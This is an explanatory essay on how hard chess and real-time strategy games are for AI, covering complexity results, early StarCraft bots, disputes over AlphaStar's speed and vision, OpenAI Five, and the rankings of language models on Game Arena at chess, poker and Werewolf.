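Commercial games are also complicated in ways that have little to do with strategy. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes much of the cost of training programs on the commercial games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* to such avoidable complexities. The paper instead uses CodeCraft, a smaller game that programs can control directly. Two games can therefore pose similar strategic problems even if one is much larger than the other.

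### Chess and StarCraft in complexity theory

Computational complexity theory defines difficulty more rigorously, as how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Real games come in fixed sizes, and Viglietta (2012) notes in *Gaming is a hard job, but someone has to do it!* that the complexity of a fixed set of levels is "merely a constant". To apply the theory to chess, researchers therefore have to imagine a board of n × n squares with more and more pieces. They also have to decide which features of the game should grow, which Viglietta calls a matter of taste and common sense.

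In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that finding a perfect strategy for n × n chess takes exponential time. If each extra row doubled the work, ten extra rows would multiply it by about a thousand. J. M. Robson proved similar results for Go and checkers. On n × n boards, all three games are EXPTIME-complete, which means that a computer can solve them in exponential time and that they are at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time.

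*Atropos-k is PSPACE-complete* (2024), which cites the proofs for chess and checkers, deals with a colouring game in PSPACE, a class that is probably easier. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows by at most some fixed factor when the board doubles in size. Othello on an n × n board is also PSPACE-complete. The difference has to do with how long a game can last. A table in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) places two-player games of limited length in PSPACE and those without a limit in EXPTIME. An Othello game has to end when the board is full, whereas chess pieces can move back and forth indefinitely without the rules that end long games in a draw.

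There are similar results for RTS games. Viglietta proved that a generalised StarCraft is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to the start. He expected most RTS games to be much harder, at the level of chess and Go. Uriarte and Ontañón discuss a simplified battle in which units don't move. Each unit has health and a fixed attack strength, both sides choose their targets at the same time, and a unit disappears when its health reaches zero. Even here, finding the optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

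None of this settles how hard ordinary chess or StarCraft is. Checkers belongs to the same class as chess and Go, but researchers have solved it on its normal 8 × 8 board. In principle, a machine could also play ordinary chess perfectly by looking up each position in a complete table. Nobody could build that table, but this practical limit is outside the theory, and the hardness results for growing boards would hold even if the table existed.

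The proofs are also about perfect play in the worst case. Proofs like Viglietta's often construct peculiar levels or positions that encode a difficult mathematical problem, and these may never come up in a normal game. A bot only needs to play better than its opponent. Churchill and his colleagues' program did not find optimal moves but still won most of its battles.

### StarCraft bots before 2017

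People played StarCraft much better than machines did. The online ladder iCCup ranked players from E at the bottom through D, C, B and A to Olympic at the top. In a 2013 survey, sixteen years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Ontañón and colleagues placed the best StarCraft bots between D and D+. Average amateurs ranked between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

In 2011, just after winning a competition for StarCraft bots with 18 entries and 2,360 games, Skynet lost easily to Oriol Vinyals, a former professional player who later led DeepMind's StarCraft project. Skynet made a hopeless early attack on a base guarded by siege tanks. In the last battle, its soldiers fired at Vinyals's medics while the tanks advanced. Buro and Churchill quote Vinyals as saying afterwards that Skynet had "good macro, generally good micro, but bad strategic decisions", and that it didn't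 scout or predict enough.

Skynet was fairly good at controlling its units, where there are more possible orders than anywhere else in the game. It failed at strategy, where a player chooses among a handful of general plans every few minutes but has to guess what the opponent is doing and change plans in time. If the number of combinations had been the main obstacle, Skynet should have been worst at controlling its units. This was only one match, but Buro and Churchill also considered high-level strategy the part of the game that AI methods had yet to master.

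Bots were also poor at learning from one game to the next. Buro and Furtak had pointed out that people need only a couple of games to find an opponent's weaknesses. Until 2012, the competition rules also prevented bots from keeping any data from earlier games. Several entries in 2011 won by making the same early attack in every game, and their opponents never learned to expect it.

Some of the gap probably existed because people had done less work on StarCraft. Chess programmers had been improving their programs since the 1950s, and IBM had paid for special chips. StarCraft programmers had no convenient way to connect a bot to the game until volunteers released an interface in 2009, and the first competition took place in 2010. Most entries came from university groups or hobbyists. DeepMind (2019) announced that its program AlphaStar, which had far more money and computing power behind it,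 had reached grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* only six years after the survey. When a machine first wins a game therefore depends on how much work and money people have put into the problem, as well as on how hard the game is.

### Winning against a particular opponent

The opponent also affects how hard a game is to win. In October 2026, a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent for *Warcraft III*, another RTS game by the makers of StarCraft. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent won 90 percent of its games against the built-in AI at the "insane" setting. That opponent sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. ToraxXx trained the agent on a single desktop computer.

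The agent receives numbers, such as the position and health of each unit, instead of screen images, which saves a great deal of computation. Voss reports that it learned through self-play, without any hand-written strategy. During training, the system also kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half the time. This helps reduce the problem of rare rewards, because an agent that always wins against a weak opponent or always loses to a strong one can't learn which of its decisions were better.

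By the Elo formula, a score of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. But that lead is only over the insane AI, which relies on extra resources and its view of the map rather than good strategy. Buro and Furtak warned in 2004 that such scripted opponents may challenge beginners, but that people quickly learn to exploit weaknesses in their rules. The agent may have done the same, since it trained against the same AI it later had to beat. The result is impressive for one person with one computer, but it gives little idea of how the agent would do against a good human player, who could scout its base and change plans.

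Generals.io is a much simpler RTS game than *Warcraft III*, but it has produced a more impressive result. In this browser game, players expand across a grid, gather armies and try to find and capture a hidden enemy general. Straka and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players, also with modest computing power. To do so, it had to beat other players, who can adapt, rather than a single built-in script.

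Even a program that beats the best players may lose to someone who knows where it is weak. Zhou and Riis mention KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and plays better than any professional. Researchers have found ways to attack it by steering games into positions it misjudges.

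## AlphaStar and the problem of a fair match

Oriol Vinyals easily beat the StarCraft bot Skynet in 2011. Seven years later, his team at DeepMind built AlphaStar, which won ten games in a row against two professional *StarCraft II* players. DeepMind had limited how fast the program could act, but many players who watched the recordings complained that it controlled its soldiers in ways no human could. If they were right, the result might show little more than that computers are fast.

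### Imitation and the league

AlphaStar's neural network chooses each order directly from what the program has observed, without searching through possible moves and replies during a game as Deep Blue did. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that DeepMind tested in 2019. The network receives an overview map and a list of the visible units with their properties. It chooses an action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before observing the game again. There are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. This is far fewer than the 10⁵⁰ combinations in the survey by Ontañón and colleagues because each choice gives one order to one group of units rather than a separate order to every unit.

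AlphaStar first learned to imitate people. DeepMind trained the network to predict what the human would do next in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. At this stage AlphaStar already ranked above 84 percent of human players.

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan hadn't expected imitation to work in such a long game. Irpan (2019) explains in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that a program that copies people eventually makes a mistake and reaches a situation those people never faced. It has nothing to copy there, so it makes more mistakes. If the expected loss at each step is ε and the game lasts T steps, the total loss can grow in proportion to T²ε, so a game ten times as long can have a hundred times the loss. Yet even the early version of AlphaStar reached Gold, the third-lowest of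 the game's seven leagues, by imitation alone.

DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own games. AlphaZero had started with random moves, but this would probably have failed in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it switches to aircraft, it will play worse at first because it hasn't learned to use them, and it is very unlikely to find the thousands of right orders by chance. The researchers therefore penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from human behaviour, and in some games they rewarded it for following a particular human player's opening. In a smaller experiment with one race on one map, the program reached an Elo rating of 1540 with all these aids. Without any human data it reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

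Ordinary self-play caused another problem. Some StarCraft strategies beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that plays only against its latest version may cycle through them without getting better. In the smaller experiment, a program trained by self-play alone had a respectable rating of 1519, but it won only 46 percent of its games against its toughest earlier version.

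DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of programs, called agents, that played one another. The system regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league, so that old strategies stayed available as opponents. Each race had one main agent, which was trained to beat all the others. It played about a third of its games against itself and most of the rest against frozen copies, more often those it found hardest to beat. The probability of meeting a given copy was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's chance of beating that copy and p sets how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. A copy that the main agent always beats therefore has a weight of 0 and is never chosen for these games. Suppose p is 1 and the agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it plays them in 7, 36 and 57 percent of these games.

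The league also contained exploiters, which DeepMind compares to friends who help a player practise. A main exploiter trained only to beat the current main agents. Once it won more than 70 percent of its games against all three of them, or ran out of time, the system added a copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation stage so it could find another weakness. Meanwhile, the main agents had to learn a defence. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that all the players in the league shared. In the smaller experiment, main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and league exploiters raised it to 1824.

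The full league ran for 44 days with twelve agents in training, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors, and produced almost 900 players. A finished agent needs only one good graphics card to play.

### The matches

The AlphaStar of December 2018 was a preliminary version that had trained in a simpler league for up to 14 days. It could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on a single map. On 12 December it won 5–0 against Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional who normally played Zerg. A week later it won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), whom DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks among the ten strongest Protoss players.

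DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when it showed the recordings in a live stream. MaNa then played one more game live against a new version of AlphaStar that could see only part of the map at a time. He repeatedly flew two Immortals, powerful ground units, into its base. AlphaStar never defended well against these attacks, and MaNa won with a large army of Immortals.

That summer DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European ladder, the ranking system of the game's official server. Players could choose whether to take part, but they didn't know which opponent was the machine. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some of them worked it out after 50 games because three accounts had played the same number of games. DeepMind then switched accounts regularly.

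| Date | Opponent | Conditions for AlphaStar | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO | No camera, Protoss only, one map | 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | The same | 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Camera, Protoss only, one map | 0–1 |
| Summer 2019 | Ladder players | Camera, stricter speed limit, all three races, four maps | 61 wins in the final 90 games |

AlphaStar reached grandmaster rank with all three races, and its average rating was higher than that of 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players. The ladder uses a match-making rating (MMR) similar to Elo. AlphaStar's rating was 6275 as Protoss, 6048 as Terran and 5835 as Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated a rating of 6334 for TLO from his 200 most recent games.

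These figures allow a rough comparison with the match in December. In the ladder's formula, a player's chance of winning is about Φ(D/568), where D is the player's lead in rating and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. As Protoss, AlphaStar trailed TLO by 59 points, which gives it about a 46 percent chance of beating him. Its chance was 31 percent as Terran and 19 percent as Zerg. The ladder version would therefore have been the underdog against a player whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0. Thirty games per race leave AlphaStar's ratings uncertain by well over 100 points, and TLO had played the earlier match with an unfamiliar race. Still, the ladder results do not suggest that AlphaStar could have repeated its ten straight wins under the new conditions.

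Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, AlphaStar did not beat the best player in the world. David Churchill, who had developed search methods for StarCraft battles, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to world champion level. He also thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. The ladder was a poor test of this, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody could knowingly play AlphaStar repeatedly to look for a weakness.

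### Speed

DeepMind told viewers in January that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

Irpan (2019) recounts in the first part of his post that viewers had spotted bursts of 900 and even 1500 actions per minute (APM). DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The 5-second cap allows 50 actions, so the program could perform 25 in one second, a rate of 1500 APM, and the other 25 over the next four seconds without exceeding the cap.

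Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a project that studies the progress of AI, made the most careful analysis of the recordings. Judged by actions per minute (APM) alone, AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports an average of 180 APM for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa, with five-second peaks of 495 and 615.

Korzekwa then looked at what MaNa and AlphaStar were doing when their actions per minute (APM) peaked. MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked in battle, where it moved soldiers separately, concentrated fire on weakened enemies and lifted others off the ground with a special ability. Korzekwa also tried adding many useless clicks to his own play.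 His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he did about as well as before.

To find out how fast people can fight, Korzekwa examined 15 recorded games between professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he could not confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450 without counting useless clicks or orders to the base. One professional won a game without exceeding 215 in any combat burst he measured. Even in its slowest win over MaNa, AlphaStar had a burst of almost 500. Over the five games, it averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times.

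A burst of 500 APM is about 42 actions in five seconds, compared with 35 at the middle of Korzekwa's range for the fastest people. That isn't a huge difference, but AlphaStar never missed a click. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had substantially influenced the match. He admitted that he wasn't an expert player, that he had decided by eye when someone was "in combat", and that his software sometimes misplaced actions by a few seconds. The gap could shrink if he misjudged several battles, though the ordinary human range of 200 to 350 APM is well below 500.

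DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicks or reactions. Its main evidence was that the version with a camera had done almost as well as the original in internal games. That experiment changed what the program could see but didn't slow it down, so it couldn't show whether speed had mattered.

The strongest evidence that AlphaStar won by speed comes from its use of Stalkers, early Protoss units that can teleport a short distance. Immortals normally defeat Stalkers, but in the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar wore down his Immortals with groups of Stalkers that struck and teleported away. Irpan doubted that people should copy the strategy, since it might work only with superhuman control. But he also pointed out that older bots performed thousands of actions per minute and never came close to professional level. Besides acting quickly, AlphaStar had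 to judge when to attack and when to retreat.

In a critique summarised by Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had learned useless clicking from the human players it imitated. If so, DeepMind would have had to loosen the cap on actions to leave the program enough for real orders, and in battle it could use all its allowed actions for them. This is a plausible guess, but DeepMind hasn't confirmed it.

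For the ladder, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds, less than half of what the old cap allowed. The game's counter can count one of these actions as up to three, because it records selecting a unit, choosing an ability and choosing a target separately. The limit therefore corresponds to between 264 and 792 actions per minute (APM) on the screen. In the ladder recordings that Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar peaked at only about 380 APM, and the peaks didn't occur in combat.

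Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different limits, again in the smaller experiment:

| Limit, compared with the one on the ladder | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1145 |
| 25% | 1419 |
| 50% | 1536 |
| 100% | 1540 |
| 200% | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

Halving the limit on how fast AlphaStar could act made almost no difference to its strength. Removing the limit made the agent weaker, perhaps because it spent its training perfecting small fights instead of learning a variety of strategies. The opponents were other programs, so the experiment can't show how MaNa would have done against a slower AlphaStar. But it does show that AlphaStar's later strength didn't depend on acting as fast as its rules allowed.

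### The camera

Human players see one screenful of the battlefield in detail and have to move the camera to look elsewhere. In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see every unit on the map that the fog of war didn't hide, so it could direct Stalkers on several sides of MaNa's army at once. It also received the units as data instead of pictures. A Dark Templar, which a person can notice only as a faint shimmer, appeared with its exact position. When MaNa sent some in, AlphaStar immediately began building units that could detect them.

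DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals did. The version with a camera also reached a rating above 7000 in internal games, almost as high as the version without one. MaNa then beat it in its only public game, and players on the forum TL.net argued about whether one game could count for more than the internal rating. *StarCraft* players had good reason to distrust that rating, because it came from games between programs, and a person may try things that none of those programs do.

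Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss. Controlling the camera may have been too hard for AlphaStar. It had also trained for only seven days, and agents with about that much training had lost 94 percent of their games to the ones that beat MaNa. Finally, AlphaStar may have had obvious flaws all along, which MaNa discovered in his sixth game. Korzekwa leaned towards the first two. His description of the ladder games gives some support to the third, since AlphaStar sometimes blocked itself into its base with its own buildings or stuck to a plan that wasn't working.

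Some players thought the dispute about hands and eyes missed the point, because people are also limited by how fast they can think. MaNa could press keys at 615 APM when he didn't have to decide anything. In a battle he slowed down because he first had to work out which order to give. Slow hands don't explain why people lose to AlphaZero at speed chess either. By this argument, AlphaStar was simply better at the skill that separates professionals from amateurs.

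This is partly right, but physical execution also matters, because switching between two familiar keys is physically easier than picking one damaged Stalker out of a moving crowd with a mouse. Even if thinking was the main limit, AlphaStar's advantage lay in making many small decisions quickly. Buro and others had recommended real-time strategy games largely because they also require planning and guessing what an opponent is hiding, which are different abilities.

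### What a fair match has to fix

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness for real-time games between people and computers. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) tried to define it by listing seven ways in which the two sides can differ. They may receive different information and act by different means or at different speeds. They may have had different amounts of practice, different ready-made knowledge, such as opening books, and different computing power. People also get tired and afraid, and machines lack common sense. The paper also discusses the rules of each contest, since organisers can simplify the game for the machine. The table covers the points that caused most of the arguments.

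| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | OpenAI Five, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Moves that an operator types in | Data on visible units across the map | Full data only within the camera view | Data on all visible units, no camera |
| Means of acting | An operator moves the pieces | Direct commands | Direct commands, some only within the camera view | Direct commands |
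| Speed | Same time limit as Kasparov | Up to 50 actions in 5 seconds | Up to 22 actions in 5 seconds | Reaction time of 200–250 milliseconds |
| Training | Openings and tuning by grandmasters | Human games and league play | Human games and a larger league | Self-play with hand-made rewards |
| Rules | Standard chess | One race, one map | All races, four maps | Restricted choice of heroes |

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the team version of an earlier system that played *Dota 2* one against one. Like *StarCraft*, *Dota 2* runs in real time with hidden information, but each player controls one hero on a team of five instead of an economy and an army. In 2018 OpenAI Five beat a team of semi-professionals but lost to professionals. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions.

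Players complained about OpenAI Five for much the same reasons as they did about AlphaStar. It had direct access to the health and attack strength of every visible unit, whereas a person has to click on each unit to see them. Its reaction time sounded human, but it reacted that quickly every time, which people can do only some of the time. Irpan describes a game in which a human player chose Axe, a hero who has to jump close to his enemies. Each time Axe jumped, OpenAI Five disabled him with a spell before he could act.

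The rules mattered more in *Dota 2* than in StarCraft. OpenAI at first removed a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and gave each player an invulnerable courier to carry items. It dropped most of these simplifications after players objected, but it never allowed the full choice of heroes. Beating the world champions at this version is a remarkable result, but the champions were used to choosing from many more heroes.

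After the match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and the program won 99.4 percent of the competitive games. AlphaStar's 99.8 percent is the share of players ranked below it, not its win rate. It won only 68 percent of its last 90 games because the ladder matched it with strong opponents. One human team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. Players on the StarCraft ladder could not practise against AlphaStar in this way.

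In chess, it hardly matters that an operator moves the pieces for the machine, because players don't win by moving pieces quickly. The complaints about Deep Blue therefore concerned preparation and fatigue. Kasparov hadn't seen the machine's recent games, and TLO and MaNa had a similar difficulty with AlphaStar. DeepMind used a different agent in every game, so they couldn't learn one opponent's habits over a five-game series, as they would have against a person.

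Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that is practically a human being, with a human body and history. That is true, but most matches don't need to be fair in every respect. A match can test whether a program plans better than a professional as long as the program has no advantage in speed or vision. DeepMind could have limited AlphaStar to a speed safely below a human's, so that nobody could attribute a win to fast clicking. Outside games, advantages in speed and vision can be welcome. A program that runs a power grid, for example, should watch everything and react as fast as it can.

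DeepMind asked professionals and the game's makers to help set AlphaStar's limits for the ladder. TLO wrote that AlphaStar now felt "very fair" and no longer seemed superhuman. His opinion is valuable because he had played the earlier version, but he had also joined the team and co-written the paper, so a player without ties to DeepMind would have been a better judge.

### The reception compared with 1997

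AlphaStar seems to have drawn much less public attention than Deep Blue. Stokel-Walker (2019) reported in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* that more than 55,000 people watched the live stream. Saletan had reported 4 million internet visitors for the chess match, when far fewer people were online, though the two figures don't measure the same thing. General news outlets did cover AlphaStar. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, Newcomb (2019) wrote in Fortune that there was still "a flicker of hope for humans", because MaNa had won one game out of eleven. Newcomb was joking about the kind of alarm that Newsweek had printed in earnest.

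On TL.net, beneath *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), some StarCraft players wrote that AlphaStar was playing a different game, and one compared its precise control to a gift of extra minerals. Others objected that TLO hadn't played his usual race. Defenders answered that AlphaStar had judged well when to fight and had made better decisions than any earlier bot. The Escapist criticised DeepMind's statement that the matches took place without any game restrictions, since AlphaStar could handle only one of the six possible pairings of races. Young, in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the program groundbreaking but thought its developers had overstated how closely its limits matched a human's.

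Irpan saw this anger as another case of the AI effect. He thought people should at least admire a program that could beat professionals in any way. But he also gave a better explanation for the anger. DeepMind had told viewers that AlphaStar acted at human speed, and they then watched it do things that no human could. He suspected they wouldn't have minded thousands of actions per minute if DeepMind had announced them from the start. These critics were holding DeepMind to its own description of the match, not inventing a new standard after the machine had passed the old one.

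Kasparov had suggested that a person secretly helped Deep Blue, but nobody seriously suggested this of AlphaStar. DeepMind published recordings of all eleven games on the day of the broadcast, so Korzekwa and the players on TL.net could count actions and examine individual battles for themselves. Kasparov had to wait until after the match for IBM's printouts.

Several things could explain why the wider public reacted less than in 1997. Irpan thought years of progress reports had reduced the surprise. Korzekwa's informal survey slightly supports this. Of 20 respondents, eight had expected such a result at about that time, seven later and one earlier, while four had no expectation. But he recruited them from his friends and colleagues and a Facebook group, so they don't represent the public. Expectation also can't be the whole reason, because computer scientists had expected Deep Blue to win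 too.

People had also seen machines win many games by 2019. *Take That, Humans*, a newsletter article, lists Othello, checkers, chess, Go and poker before StarCraft, and adds that a large gap remains between mastering a video game and practical uses. Each new defeat probably shocked people less, but no one seems to have measured this.

The differences between the two events are easier to document. Kasparov was the world champion and a celebrity, and he lost in public after a week of suspense. TLO and MaNa were little known outside StarCraft, and they had lost weeks before the public heard about it. The human player won the only game that viewers could follow without knowing the result. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* made fun of DeepMind for showing only recordings of its wins.

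In October, DeepMind announced a stronger result for AlphaStar, which had reached grandmaster rank under the stricter limits. Even people who followed the game had mixed responses. One user commented beneath *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* that they were "not very impressed at all". MaNa found the new games compelling, but told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

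## General-purpose models at chess and StarCraft

Deep Blue and AlphaStar were specialist systems that could each play only one game. General-purpose models are large language models that learn mainly from text, and people use them for writing, programming and answering questions. In 2025 researchers began ranking them at chess, and later at poker and StarCraft. Specialist systems could already play these games well, and the researchers wanted to find out whether a model made for other purposes could too. McDermott had called Deep Blue only a little bit intelligent because it could do nothing besides chess. That objection wouldn't apply to a language model that played equally well.

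AI companies also needed new tests. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, an August 2025 announcement, describes two problems with fixed sets of questions. A model may have seen the answers during training, and the test no longer separates the best models once they score close to 100 percent. Asking people to vote for the better answer avoids both problems, but the results then depend on the voters' taste. A game has a definite result, and it becomes harder as the opponents improve. Google expected the models to do badly at first, and conceded that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat all of them "without a doubt".

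### Chess without a chess program

The announcement introduced Game Arena, a public competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for chess. On each turn, the model receives a line of text encoding the position and all the moves so far, and must reply with one move in standard notation. It cannot consult a chess program, and it gets no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the system reports only that the move is invalid. A model that fails four times in a row loses the game.

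Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a three-day knockout tournament between eight models. Each match lasted up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) warned that such models were known for illegal moves and "absurd resignations", and quoted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who wrote that they played "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, and xAI's Grok 4 came second.

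A knockout of four-game matches is a poor way to rank players, so the organisers based their ratings on at least 40 games between each pair of models, most of them played out of public view. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings from August 2025 of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. By Plaat's guide, o3 was a middling player. Game Arena estimates these ratings by playing the models against Stockfish at several reduced strengths and using reference ratings from a list for chess programs, so the estimates are only a rough guide to how the models would do against people.

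Google's own models had taken the lead by February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash 1297, followed by o3 at 1009 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 933. These ratings can't be compared directly with the August 2025 estimates, which put o3 at 1686, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 0 and measured the others from there. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 86 percent against o3.

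Stockfish's analysis of the games shows that the models played about equally well in the opening and differed more in the middle of the game. Illegal moves followed the same pattern. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and only about 10 to 20 percent of the retries in such games came in the first half. Weak models often proposed a move that left their own king in check. They seem to have memorized standard openings and lost track of the board once play moved beyond them.

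All the models also favoured one opening, the Sicilian Defence. To test whether the ranking depended on memorised lines, the organisers ran a second competition in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings, after one move by each side. The ranking hardly changed, except that the two Gemini models swapped places. This is only a partial check, because a model trained on many chess books will have memorised how popular openings continue. But memorised openings can't explain why the gap between the models grew later on.

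Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute force, much as people do, and that their written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Language models don't examine millions of positions a second, but the ratings can't show whether the reasons a model writes down actually produce its moves. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that Game Arena ranks models by the outcomes of games, whatever the quality of the reasoning behind them.

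Tests with different models and rules can give much worse results. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games under four sets of conditions. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that moved at random. By contrast, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the chess website Lichess. That would put Gemini about 270 points below the site's median FIDE Master and 530 below its median grandmaster.

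### Poker, Werewolf and an overall rating

DeepMind added two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and Werewolf in February 2026 because, in Kelly's words, people rarely have "the perfect information found on a chessboard". Libratus had won at this form of poker in 2017. Werewolf is a conversation game for eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves eliminate a villager each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to expel. A model has to lie well as a werewolf and detect lies as a villager.

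Luck plays a large part in poker, so each pair of models played 20,000 hands. They played each series of 100 hands twice and swapped seats and cards the second time so that neither benefited from better cards. The table gives the February 2026 results for seven of the models. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets in a hand, and each player started every hand with chips worth 100 big blinds.

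| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker | Place in Werewolf, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |

For these models, strength in chess was a poor guide to strength in poker. Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player, lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5, which was near the bottom in chess, made a profit. Gemini 3 Pro played too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and the opponent raised, it folded 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5.2. Boldness alone didn't help either, since GPT-5 mini raised with almost every hand from the small blind and lost more than any other model.

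The latest ratings cover ten games, including checkers, bargaining and a word game, with results up to 11 November 2026 (8 October for poker). *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines 147,015 games among 39 models into one rating, in which each of the ten games counts equally. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of about 59 percent in an average game. These are not chess ratings and can't be compared with the 1325 that Gemini 3 Pro had in February. Only 28 of the models have poker results, so the ratings of the newest models probably leave poker out.

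A single rating can hide large differences between models. In an earlier version of the table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, but Opus 5 beat Sol at checkers and similar board games, though not at chess, and Sol won at poker and bargaining. In each group of games, the winner also produced roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn. The two models may therefore differ partly in how much they reason in each kind of game, not just in skill.

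Kelly calls Game Arena independent, but its organisers work for Google, whose models lead the chess and overall rankings. They have published the code and game records so outsiders can check the results, and in February they reported that their best chess model was losing at poker. But outsiders cannot check how much chess each company included in its models' training. A model that had practised chess intensively would still be general-purpose because it could do other things, but its rating would be weaker evidence of how well general ability carries over to a new game.

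### A chess network inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton tested Gemini and Sol mainly for comparison with their own model, Queen. Language models explain chess moves fluently but often choose bad ones, so Queen combines one with a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like other chess programs, chooses excellent moves but can't explain them. The language model is SmolLM3, a small general-purpose model with almost no training in chess. Extra layers between the two let SmolLM3 use Leela's internal representation of the position while it writes.

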